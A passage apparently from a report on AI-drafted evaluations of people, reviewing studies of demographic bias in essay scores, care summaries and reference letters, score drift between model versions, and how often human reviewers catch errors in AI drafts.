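But a name is only one cue to a person's demographic group. According to *It's How You Ask* (2026), users' writing style influenced language models more than explicit markers of gender such as names. The study looked at the models' users, so it applies most directly to employees who have AI draft their self-evaluations. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) states a related problem in its title. Removing names may not help much. In *Does the Prompt-Based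 Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, GPT-4o could to some extent infer students' demographic characteristics from their essays alone.

A swap test also misses any bias in the source material. If supervisors write down late calls only when the trainee studied abroad, the software could pass by summarising those supervisors' forms the same way under any name. And when the two outputs differ, the test doesn't show which is right.

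### Essay scores

The longest record of such comparisons is for e-rater, the ETS essay-scoring engine. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) reports that e-rater's average scores on the GRE were almost identical to human averages for most groups, but that it scored essays from mainland China much higher than human raters did. This puzzled the researchers because they saw no such difference for other Asian countries, or even for Taiwan, which shares a language with the mainland.

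FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* cites a 2012 study which found that automated scoring inflated the TOEFL scores of students from China, Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong. The human scores may have been better, because some students may have memorised well-structured paragraphs that human raters could easily see were off topic.

When human and machine scores differ, it isn't always clear which are at fault. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, examined such differences on an older version of the GRE and asked whether the engine, the human raters or both had caused them. The raters seemed to apply rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a rater might refuse a high score to any essay without an argument, while in e-rater's total good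 grammar would make up for the missing argument. This would help or hurt any group whose essays tend to be strong in argument and weak in grammar, or the reverse.

These gaps did not harm anyone's GRE result, because ETS used e-rater only to check the human score. With AI-drafted evaluations, a human usually checks the AI's draft instead.

Language models have produced a gap in the opposite direction. In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) had GPT-4o score essays without first showing it any graded examples. FutureEd describes the data as 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12, which expert raters had already scored from 1 to 6. GPT-4o was not given the students' ethnicity.

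| | Human average | GPT-4o average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 3.7 | 2.8 | −0.9 |
| Asian American students | 4.3 | 3.2 | −1.1 |

The deduction was about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students. Johnson and Zhang found an extra deduction of roughly a quarter of a point for Asian Americans, which they could not explain.

One possible explanation is that GPT-4o bunched its scores together, as the models that marked British psychology assignments did. It gave a 6 to only three essays, while the human raters gave a 6 to 732. Asian American students wrote the strongest essays, so bunching would lower their scores the most. Their average was 0.6 points above the overall average when humans scored the essays, and 0.4 points above it when GPT-4o did. A model that shrank every student's distance from the average by a third would produce those figures without taking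 ethnicity into account.

But bunching should also have softened the deduction for groups that scored below average, and the reported figure of 0.9 for the other groups shows no sign of that. Researchers could settle this by comparing students who got the same human score. If GPT-4o still gave the Asian Americans among them lower scores, bunching couldn't be the reason. Even if bunching is the reason, it still disadvantages students who miss a top mark because the software rarely awards one.

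An earlier language model, BERT, erred in the opposite direction, scoring Asian Americans' answers on a reading test higher than human scorers did. So a school can't assume that a new scoring engine will favour or penalise the same groups as the old one.

English learners are also at risk, because fluency affects an essay's grammar and wording more than its ideas. Huang and Wilson (2025) found that both a traditional scoring engine and language models departed from human scores for these students. The traditional engine's gaps were larger overall. The language models' gaps were subtler, which is better for the students but makes the gaps easier for a school to miss. Testing for them requires essays paired with information about the writers, such as the roughly 24,000 described in The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*. Few employers have similar data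 for their appraisals.

### Summaries of care records

The strongest evidence on narratives is the English experiment that produced the two Joneses, reported in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025). Rickman took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in one London borough, used Meta's Llama 3 to make a male and a female version of each, and discarded pairs that didn't match sentence by sentence. Four models then summarised every version at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

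Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women. Google's Gemma differed in many ways:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Times used about men | Times used about women |
|---|---|---|
| unable | 373 | 276 |
| complex | 167 | 105 |
| disabled | 18 | 1 |
| despite | 478 | 753 |

Gemma often described women as coping "despite" their impairments, and it tended to be vaguer about women's illnesses than men's. In one pair of descriptions, the man received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

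Rickman checked whether Gemma had invented diagnoses for men or left them out for women. He found only 18 invented medical terms across all four models, so the difference came mainly from omission. The vague sentence about the woman's complications is true, so a social worker checking for false statements would not catch what it leaves out.

The experiment used small 2024 models, Llama 3 and Gemma, two other models from 2019, and notes shorter than a full care record. Rickman did not test whether social workers would offer the women less help. He argues that they might, since councils allocate care by need, and he doubts that meeting the person would fully undo the effect of the notes. Other researchers have found Llama 3 more biased when summarising Wikipedia text, so the lack of bias found here may not carry over to other tasks. But the experiment shows that a council could face a choice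 between two products that look equally good when only one treats people equally.

### Reference letters

Research on reference letters mostly counts agentic language, which presents someone as assertive and taking the lead, and communal language, which presents them as warm and helpful. Readers tend to see agentic language as a better reason to hire, according to *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), the study that began this line of work on AI. The models in that study wrote more agentic letters for men and more communal ones for women from biographies that differed only in gender.

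Later results are less consistent. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 write 1,400 letters for the 200 most popular male and female names in the United States. Letters for women contained more communal or doubt-raising language on four of six prompts. But contrary to the researchers' expectations, women got more agentic language than men on some prompts and less on others.

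The prompts were also unlike those a careful signer would write. One asked only for a letter for a named person "for a research position", so the model had little but the name to base the letter on. A signer who supplies real achievements gives the model other material to use, though Farrow's eleven forms, which were mostly ticks, would not have provided much.

Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, tested three models with 5,400 short prompts and found that the models' reviews of Black professors, especially Black women, were often the least agentic. They also report that the models were more gender-biased than human writers. That comparison is unsound for letters, because they had no human-written letters and used other AI-written ones instead. It is not entirely sound for the other texts either, because the human reviews of professors described real people, while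 the AI-written ones described invented people.

The same study tested the effect of telling models to avoid bias. On an index where 0 means no difference between groups, this instruction cut the gender difference in ChatGPT's letters from 44 to 3 but raised the racial difference from 8 to 51. Averaged over all three kinds of text, it made Llama 3 less biased and Mistral more biased. An employer who adds the instruction and then checks only for gender bias could wrongly conclude that it has solved the problem.

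The newest replication found much less gender bias. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, gave ChatGPT-5 thirty detailed prompts about applicants in orthopaedic surgery, once for "Hannah" and once for "Eric". Agentic words made up 2.1% of her letters and 2.2% of his, and communal words made up 0.9% of both.

Hannah's letters contained significantly more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication. Mao and colleagues conclude that these differences are systematic, but their evidence is weak. They tested 30 measures apart from the plainly gendered words, so one or two would probably have looked significant by chance, and they report no correction for this. When they repeated the experiment with the name "Alex" and changed only the pronouns, all three differences disappeared and a new one appeared in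 the use of words such as "dependable" and "loyal".

Mao and colleagues used newer models and fuller prompts than Kaplan and colleagues, so either change could explain the different results. Thirty pairs are also too few to detect a small difference, so newer models may still have the bias.

Wording and scores can also favour different groups. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), seven of ten models in one study of real CVs were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. A woman could therefore get a higher rating than a man but a less impressive written evaluation, and a company that checked only ratings would think the evaluation favoured her.

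### How people write about men and women

AI learned to write recommendation letters from human ones, which are often biased. Systematic reviews cited by Kaplan and colleagues found that letters for men in academic medicine use more agentic language and name more specific accomplishments, while letters for women more often mention their personal lives or give only faint assurance that they can do the job.

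Not all studies find this pattern. Mao and colleagues cite a review that found no significant bias against women in letters for orthopaedic surgery. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* also found no significant gender difference in its main analysis of 431 letters for neurology applicants.

Everyday evaluations may show more than recommendation letters, which are nearly always positive. In *Examining Gender-Based Differences in Quantitative Ratings and Narrative Comments in Faculty Assessments*, Hane, Lee and colleagues analysed 2,164 anonymous assessments that trainee doctors wrote about their teachers at the University of Minnesota. Women received 17% fewer words about ability or assertiveness than men, but about as many communal words.

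The writer's gender made a bigger difference than the gender of the person being evaluated. Women trainees used 37% more words about ability and assertiveness than men trainees did, partly because their comments were a quarter longer. Software that drafted every comment might remove some of this variation, along with any bias specific to one writer.

The Minnesota figures can't prove bias, because nobody had two teachers who differed only in gender. They also cover juniors' evaluations of seniors, while most evaluations in personnel files are written by seniors about juniors. And this research comes from medicine, so it is only a rough guide to how managers at a bank write about their staff.

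### Whether AI help narrows or widens a writer's bias

*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI would worsen or reduce evaluators' existing bias, in a laboratory experiment with 123 undergraduates. Each student read a short biography of a recent graduate and wrote a career plan for that person. The biographies were identical except for whether the graduate was a man or a woman, which the researchers assigned at random. They also randomly assigned each student to work alone, with an ordinary AI assistant, or with one secretly instructed to favour gender stereotypes.

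A classifier then measured what share of each plan's sentences were agentic.

| Help the student had | Plans for men | Plans for women | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75.0% | 63.2% | 11.7 |
| Neutral AI | 67.6% | 64.4% | 3.2 |
| Biased AI | 72.3% | 48.1% | 24.2 |

The biased assistant made the students' writing more biased. It also led them to recommend a stereotypical job in 71% of plans, compared with 45% without AI. The students resisted a little, since this 26-point gap was smaller than the 34-point gap when the biased model wrote plans by itself.

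Hossain and colleagues suggest that a carefully configured assistant can reduce bias, and the neutral one may have done so. But its results did not differ significantly from those of students who worked alone. Most of the apparent narrowing of the gap between men and women came from plans for men becoming less agentic, while plans for women hardly changed. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the men had been overpraised.

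The experiment shows that a writer can absorb a tool's bias. It can't show how much bias ordinary products pass on, because no supplier would knowingly sell a tool with those instructions. The students also wrote the final text themselves, and a signer who only edits a finished draft might pass on more of the tool's bias.

Earlier studies of people writing with software had mixed results. In one that Hossain and colleagues describe, writers kept producing stereotypes even when the software suggested words that contradicted those stereotypes. In another, neither the German peer-review software nor the students who used it showed measurable gender bias.

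A much larger trial on grading has been registered, but its registry entry has no results. In *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali planned to have 3,000 teachers each mark one handwritten answer, with a randomly chosen student's name attached. A third of the teachers would have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and a third an assistant that the researchers had trained to be either fair or harsh. The trial should be able to show whether AI reduces the effect of a name on a grade, but it would not show the effect on written comments.

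### Why biased wording is harder to see than a biased score

Differences between groups are harder to find in written evaluations than in scores, which an employer can average in a spreadsheet. Reading the evaluations one at a time does not help much, because the differences are slight in any one of them.

In Rickman's experiment, Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries about men and 3,702 about women. It used "unable" about ten times per hundred summaries of men and about seven times per hundred summaries of women. It also used one more physical health term per five or six summaries for men than for women. These differences are so small that they show up only across many hundreds of records, so a social worker who read a dozen summaries would not notice them, and neither would Farrow, whose fourteen drafts might include seven about women.

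None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported anything unusual in its suggestions, even though the bias was substantial. Each student wrote about only one person, so they never saw how the assistant would have described someone of the other sex.

Even with enough texts, researchers have to decide what to count, because the same word can help one person and harm another. "Independent" is praise for a surgeon, but in a care assessment it may leave someone without a carer. Gemma's summaries were more negative about men, which probably helped them in the care setting.

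The measuring tools can also be wrong. Rickman tried three programs that rate how positive a text is, and dropped one because it gave different ratings to the original notes when only the gender changed. Ratings from the other two barely correlated (.09). Wan and Chang found that lists of agentic and communal words classified sentences correctly only 47% of the time, compared with 92% for a classifier they had trained. The test sentences had been rewritten by AI to be either agentic or communal, which probably overstated the classifier's accuracy. Still, both Kaplan and colleagues and Mao and colleagues relied on word lists, so they may have missed differences in their letters.

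People can't easily tell from their own files that an evaluation disadvantages them. A woman who asks for her file can see that the summary is polite and contains nothing false, but she can't compare it with what the software would have written about a man with the same illnesses, because that summary doesn't exist.

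## How scores shift when the model changes

Two trainees who do identical work can get different evaluations just because they were evaluated a year apart. Testing programmes had this problem long before they used software, because people's judgment of the same work also drifts.

### How testing programmes control human raters

*Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) attributes drift in human scoring to changes in the training materials, in what the trainers emphasise and in who does the scoring. ETS, where McClellan directed research on human scoring, describes several checks. Before each shift, raters score papers that experts have already scored, and anyone who fails twice can't score that day. During the shift, supervisors mix in more expert-scored papers without identifying them. In trend scoring, this year's raters rescore a sample of last year's papers.

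An anchor set is a fixed sample of already judged work that is rescored at intervals. If its scores change, the work itself can't be the reason. The change may still be legitimate, because experts sometimes revise what counts as a right answer, as they did when they decided that Pluto was not a planet.

When raters drift, a programme can retrain them or equate their scores, which means converting the scores to a common scale. If this year's raters average four points lower than last year's on the same papers, the simplest conversion adds four points to each of this year's scores.

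The choice of essays to rescore can make marking standards seem to have changed when they haven't. If a programme rescores only essays that got the top mark, for example, the new average will probably be lower, because some of the first marks were too high by chance and no new mark can be higher. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, avoid this by grouping essays by original mark and, within each group, comparing the new marks with second marks that other raters gave in the first year. They note that the same issues arise when a programme replaces one scoring engine with another.

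With such checks in place, human drift can be very small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) reports that, over three years of scoring in a large American programme, drift changed students' results by less than one point on tests with ranges of 432 to 582 points. Managers who write appraisals have no such checks, so they may well drift more, but their drift goes unmeasured because nobody asks them to rescore last year's employees.

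### Three reasons a model's scores change

A hosted model, which runs on a supplier's computers, can give the same work different scores because of chance, a new version, or a change in its instructions or settings.

A language model's scores can vary by chance because it builds its text piece by piece and usually picks each piece partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), language models graded the same 23 students' computing assignments five times. GPT-4.1, at a temperature of zero, gave 65% of the students the same total every time. GPT-5, which did not allow a temperature below 1, did so for only 13%, and one student's totals differed by five points. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee repeatable results. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports that the accuracy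 of hosted models varied by up to 15% between runs on settings that should have made them repeatable.

*On the Consistency of Automatic Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026), published in *Educational and Psychological Measurement*, found much steadier scores when it tested Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Qwen on science answers and essays. Each model gave nearly identical scores when it graded the same work again, at any temperature. The most likely explanation for the difference is that an assignment's total adds up many small decisions, and a change in any one of them changes the total.

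AI companies often release new versions of their models. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), a study of AI reviews of papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR, reports that Anthropic released five versions of its Claude Opus model between February and September 2026. An institution that buys drafting software from another company might not hear when the underlying model changes.

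Users can also change the instructions without realising it. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) reports that scores shifted when earlier grading remained in the same chat, although the order of the students made no significant difference. A manager who drafts the whole team's reviews in one chat may therefore get different results from one who opens a new chat for each person. Software suppliers add their own standing instructions, which users rarely see. When Guo replaced one such set with a single line, the share of about two dozen papers that Claude Opus 4.6 would accept fell from 82% to 57%. The same replacement changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings.

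### An audit of twelve models

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the fullest test of language models as raters. Sunkavalli preregistered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. It covered 2,377 essays: 977 practice essays by Brazilian students for ENEM, the national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 essays by American students. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored them three times each. The audit took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

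The models differed most in severity, meaning how consistently a rater scores more harshly or leniently than a reference. On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, Meta's Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them, a gap of 219 points. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays and are not a very reliable standard, but the gap between the models doesn't depend on them. On the American essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages differed by 15% to 33%.

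The audit included five changes of version, and all five shifted severity on the ENEM essays by more than chance would explain.

| Old version | New version | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

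The shifts have no consistent direction, even within the Sonnet line, so an institution can't predict the next one from the last. It also can't always keep using the old version. Midway through the study, the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 as a "legacy" model, so the audit has no Sonnet 4 scores for the American essays.

### Why correlation cannot show severity

Anyone choosing among these models by their correlation with human scores would have seen almost no difference. All twelve correlations on the ENEM essays were between .47 and .56, and the harshest model (.53) did slightly better than the most lenient (.50).

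Suppose two doctors score the same four trainees out of 100, and the second gives everyone ten points less.

| Trainee | First doctor | Distance from own average (67) | Second doctor | Distance from own average (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | −12 | 45 | −12 |
| B | 62 | −5 | 52 | −5 |
| C | 71 | +4 | 61 | +4 |
| D | 80 | +13 | 70 | +13 |

Correlation uses only the distances from each rater's own average. Multiplying each trainee's two distances and adding the products gives 144 + 25 + 16 + 169 = 354. The correlation is this total divided by the square root of the product of the two doctors' sums of squared distances. Both sums are also 354, so the correlation is 354/354 = 1, the highest possible value. Subtracting each doctor's average removed the ten points from the calculation. But if the pass mark is 60, those ten points mean that trainee B passes with the first doctor and fails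 with the second.

Weighted kappa falls when one rater is harsher, but it doesn't show which rater is harsher or by how many points. The difference between the two averages, 57 − 67 = −10, shows both.

### What did not hold up

Kappa clearly moved in four of the five version changes, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that severity would shift while kappa stayed the same. An institution that tracks only agreement would therefore probably notice a large shift, though it wouldn't know how to correct for it.

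In another preregistered test, correcting for severity produced no change beyond chance in which model agreed best with people, although the test could have detected only fairly large changes. If this result holds more generally, an institution can choose a model by its agreement with people and correct its severity afterwards.

The audit also tested for halo, the tendency to let a general impression affect separate marks for qualities such as grammar and argument. A later check on the same essays found no good evidence that the models showed more halo than trained people. The planned comparison had suggested that the models showed at least as much, but it compared marks on different kinds of essay. Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the models' halo.

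### Correcting the scores, and what remains

The obvious remedy is to calibrate the model against human raters. They score a sample of essays, and the institution adds their average minus the model's to all the model's scores. Calibrating on 100 ENEM essays reduced the models' typical error from 191 points to 160, and calibrating on just ten reduced it to 167.

Calibration helped most when scores were used to pass or fail essays. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays despite passing human scores. Calibration cut that share to 10%. But Nova Lite's scores had been nearly 150 points too low on average, and raising every score by that much also pushed weak essays above the pass mark. The share of essays wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. In total, 26% of essays were still misclassified, which is far too many for a decision that nobody else checks.

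Calibration can't fix disagreement about individual essays, and a single correction may not suit everyone. On two of the four sets of American essays, the models were relatively harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, while on another set they were relatively harsher on weak essays. Corrections also don't transfer well, because some models' severity changed considerably when they were asked for one overall mark instead of five separate ones. So a hospital would need its own anchor set, judged with its own template.

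The easiest remedy is to monitor for shifts by comparing the scores that the old and new versions give to the same essays, as Sunkavalli did. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift in Opus needed about 100. Suppose the score change varies between essays with a standard deviation of 50 points. The average change over 20 essays is then uncertain by about 50/√20 ≈ 11 points, so a 19-point shift could be noise. Over 100 essays the uncertainty falls to 50/√100 = 5 points, so the same shift is unlikely to be noise.

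Averaging repeated calls is a popular remedy, but it removes only the errors that differ from call to call. A model that is 189 points too harsh is about that harsh every time. Most of the models were already steady after one call, and on three of the four American sets even the best model was less accurate than a second trained person. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) likewise found no significant gain in accuracy from combining up to seven calls.

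Combining different models may work better. *On the Consistency of Automatic Scoring with Large Language Models* found that accuracy was strongly associated with agreement between models, but not with a model's agreement with itself, and that a majority vote across models improved the scores. A vote helps only if the models err in different directions, and the three models Corsi and colleagues tested mostly did not.

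Sunkavalli tested calibration, monitoring and separate calls after the preregistered part of the study, so the evidence for these remedies is weaker than the evidence for the shifts.

### Newer models

Suppliers have since replaced most of the audited models, but scores also shift between newer models, sometimes by more. Guo gave the same 183 randomly chosen ICLR submissions to Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5. The older model would have accepted 62% of them and the newer one 10%. Ninety-five papers moved from accept to reject, and none moved the other way. On 60 papers, the acceptance rate fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In a smaller sample, the gap between the Opus versions remained even when both were told that about 30% of papers get in. The older version accepted 92% and the newer one 12%.

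In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether newer models judge research proposals more strictly and found that they do not always do so. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5.

An average can also miss the worst changes. When Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, it gave a single score to 93% of the proposals. Its written reasons stayed specific to each proposal, so someone reading them one at a time would not have noticed that the score had become nearly useless.

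The right response depends on what has changed. If the new model only uses a higher or lower part of the scale, calibration can correct its scores. If it ranks people in a different order, no conversion will restore the old order, because two people who used to have the same score may now have different ones. The institution then has to rescore everyone or keep the old model. A model that gives nearly everybody the same score should not be used. Zhang and Yang propose using about 200 calls on an anchor set to tell these cases apart before the new model scores anyone, though their thresholds have had little testing outside their own study.

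### What drift does to a personnel file

If an employer lets software propose ratings from 1 to 5, a shift like the one between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, about 13% of the scale, would change ratings by roughly half a point. An employee whose average across several ratings was 3.9 last year would get about 3.4 this year for identical work. Anyone reading the file later would see a decline and might look for a cause in the employee's health, attitude or home life.

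The same shift can also distort comparisons between people reviewed in the same year. If the supplier updates the model in April, an employee reviewed in March has a half-point advantage over an equally good colleague reviewed in May. If the supplier allows it, an employer can avoid this by using one version for everyone in a review round. Comparisons between years would still need a correction. In a simulation of the Sonnet change, calibrating each version on 100 essays reduced a false decline of 133 points to almost zero on average, and usually to within 13 points of zero for any one institution.

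A personnel department might notice that everyone's ratings had fallen, but the cause could be a change in the model, worse work, or the hiring of many beginners. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that re-rating an anchor set of old, fixed cases can show whether the model contributed, because real changes in people's work don't affect those ratings. A reader with a single file has no anchor set. Even if the file notes the model version, the reader can tell only that the score may have shifted, not by how much.

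Employers would find an anchor set harder to keep than exam boards do. They would have to store the source material for twenty or more real evaluations indefinitely, which conflicts with the privacy reasons for deleting it. Invented cases would avoid the privacy problem but might be tidier than real ones. The human judgments in the set would also need revising whenever the standard changed. If Farrow's hospital told its trainees to call a senior doctor within 15 minutes instead of 45, Wilk's 40-minute delay would deserve a different judgment.

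### Drift in wording

These shifts are all in scores or accept-or-reject verdicts. Researchers have measured drift in the tone of written evaluations far less, and apparently not at all for evaluations of people in permanent records. Given Wilk's eleven forms, one version of a model might write "one delayed call" where the next writes "a pattern of delayed escalation", and neither phrase comes with a score to compare.

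The closest evidence is an experiment in which Guo removed the scores and recommendations from paper reviews written by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, then had models rate each paper from the remaining text alone. Replacing Opus 4.6's text with Opus 5.5's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 percentage points, and the drop was the same when a model from another company rated the papers. After a rewrite that kept every technical point but removed the evaluative wording, the drop was 24 points. Tone therefore seems to account for perhaps a third of the effect, and the choice of what to mention for most of it.

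The rewritten reviews by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model checked a sample of these weaknesses and found that the papers' text supported 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. A personnel file could likewise gain many more criticisms when the model changes, even if every added criticism passes a check against the sources. It is uncertain how far this result carries over, because the reviews were of papers and their readers were models. A credentials committee might react less to a longer list.

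A hospital could measure how changing the model affects its evaluations. It would take the forms for 100 past trainees, remove the names, and have the old and new versions of its software each draft three evaluations per trainee from the same forms and template. The repeated drafts would show how much the wording varies by chance. Doctors who sit on credentials committees would then read the drafts without knowing which version wrote them, and say whether each one raised concerns about appointing the trainee. No doctor would see the same trainee twice.

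If 20% of the old version's drafts raised concerns and 30% of the new version's did, the hospital would need at least about 300 readings of drafts from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A second group of doctors would read the same drafts rewritten as plain lists of claims, to separate the effect of tone from that of content. The hospital should also have senior doctors spend their usual amount of time editing some of the drafts before the committee members read them, because a difference that editing removes would never reach anyone's file.

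## Whether reviewers catch the errors they sign for

A signer who notices an invented event, a slanted summary or a change of tone can remove it before it reaches anyone's file. Researchers can't easily measure how often signers notice such errors, because nobody knows where the errors are in an ordinary draft. The most direct studies therefore plant errors and count how many remain after review.

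### Why a careful reader can miss an error

Farrow read Wilk's draft and missed the mistake that mattered. This could have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgment close to a suggested value or draft, whatever its source. Farrow had not yet formed a view of Wilk's year when she read "pattern of delayed escalation", so she started from that phrase and adjusted the wording around it. A draft by her chief resident could have influenced her in the same way.

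Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It would explain why Farrow might have questioned the resident about the phrase but not the software. *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* (Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of it: people accept a wrong suggestion, or they overlook a problem because they trust the output too much. Farrow did both when she kept the "pattern" and didn't notice that the remark about good reflection was gone.

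Fluent text can also make a reader less careful. Software writes just as smoothly from one form as from eleven. Several assessors in a study by Ersozlu and colleagues said they needed to slow down at borderline decisions because a fluent draft could hide thin evidence.

Even an alert and suspicious signer may have no independent knowledge of what happened. Farrow was not on the ward that November night, so rereading the sentence more carefully would not have helped her.

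Time pressure makes this worse. If the other trainees had as many forms as Wilk, Farrow's fourteen drafts drew on about 150 forms, which would have taken much of her afternoon to read. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which people anchored more strongly on AI advice when they had less time to decide. Thorough checking can also cancel the software's benefit, as it did for some of the social workers who checked line by line, so a busy signer has a reason to skip it.

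### A wrong mark from a colleague or from AI

An experiment in Greece partly separated the effect of the AI label from the effect of seeing any suggestion. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers a student's exercise in their own subject, already marked 5 out of 10.

Each teacher saw an exercise that had been given an incorrect mark of 5. Some saw one with four correct answers out of five, which deserved an 8, so the mark was too harsh. Others saw one with only one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers told teachers, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

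Teachers could find the error by checking the exercise against a list beside it that showed which answers were right. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. For example, a teacher who raised the harsh 5 to 7 left a gap of 1.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
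| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers were somewhat more willing to leave an unfairly low mark in place when they thought AI had given it. For these harsh errors, the gap was 0.20 points larger under the AI label, an increase of about 14%. The paper reports 22% because it uses an estimate of 0.302 points, which adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and background. The adjusted estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the two figures are compatible.

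But the label explains only part of the failure. The suggested mark was three points too low. Teachers who thought a colleague had given it left an average of 1.38 points, or 46% of the error, uncorrected, and those who thought AI had given it left 53%. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested mark, whether it was harsh or lenient. Since most of the error left under the AI label also remained under the colleague label, a hospital that replaced its software with junior doctors might remove only the smaller part of the problem.

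It is uncertain how much of the gap is due to anchoring, because every teacher saw a suggested mark. Some may have given partial credit for a wrong answer and would have missed the "fair" mark even without a suggestion. The same team has registered a trial that would help separate these explanations, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025). It includes a group that gets no suggestion and another that gets a short explanation with the AI's mark, but the registry entry has no results.

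The label made no significant difference for lenient errors. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.63 points in one direction to 0.41 in the other, so an effect as large as the one for harsh errors is possible. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks. Under both labels, teachers left more of the lenient error uncorrected than of the harsh one, perhaps because they disliked giving anyone 2 out of 10.

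If the same thing happens with trainee evaluations, unfair criticism from software will be the hardest kind to remove, which would be especially bad for Wilk. Undeserved praise could also do harm, though mostly to patients.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the teachers' view of the AI as competent and responsible. That explanation is shaky because the teachers gave those ratings after they had chosen a mark, and in both scenarios they rated the AI as less able than the colleague. The effect appeared strongest among teachers who were under 51, held postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, but employers should at least not assume that the staff who are keenest to use AI will be the best at checking its work.

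The experiment also differs greatly from reviewing a personnel file. Each teacher reviewed one short exercise in a survey that typically took seven minutes, and no real student's mark depended on it. The teachers reviewed a number, while Farrow has to judge a paragraph in which several claims could be wrong. She also has no list showing which claims are right. That might make her rely on the draft more or prompt her to think for herself, and the experiment can't show which.

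### Where reviewers did well with AI drafts

The suggested mark could not help the Greek teachers, because it was always wrong. Real drafts are mostly right, and someone who reviews a good draft may do better than someone who starts without one.

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested this in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants at the University of Michigan. Twice in a semester, students wrote an essay, received comments from a teaching assistant and revised it. Each teaching assistant used AI drafts for one assignment but not for the other.

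For each item in the marking guide, the software highlighted the relevant sentences in the essay, judged whether the student had met the requirement and suggested a comment. The final comment boxes stayed empty until the assistant filled them in, so an assistant could not send AI feedback without entering it.

Scores rose by an average of 23 percentage points between the two versions of an essay when the assistant had AI drafts, and by 17 when the assistant did not. After adjusting for other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated the benefit at 5 points. The assistants accepted 88.7% of the AI's judgments about the marking guide and reversed the rest. They also said the software had caught mistakes in the essays that they had missed, a benefit that people worried about weak review can easily overlook.

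The improvement in scores is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers scored the essays with the same AI process that had produced the suggestions, so students who followed a suggestion would tend to score higher. The two groups did about equally well on a later test of the material, which people marked without knowing who had received which feedback. The assistants also saved no time.

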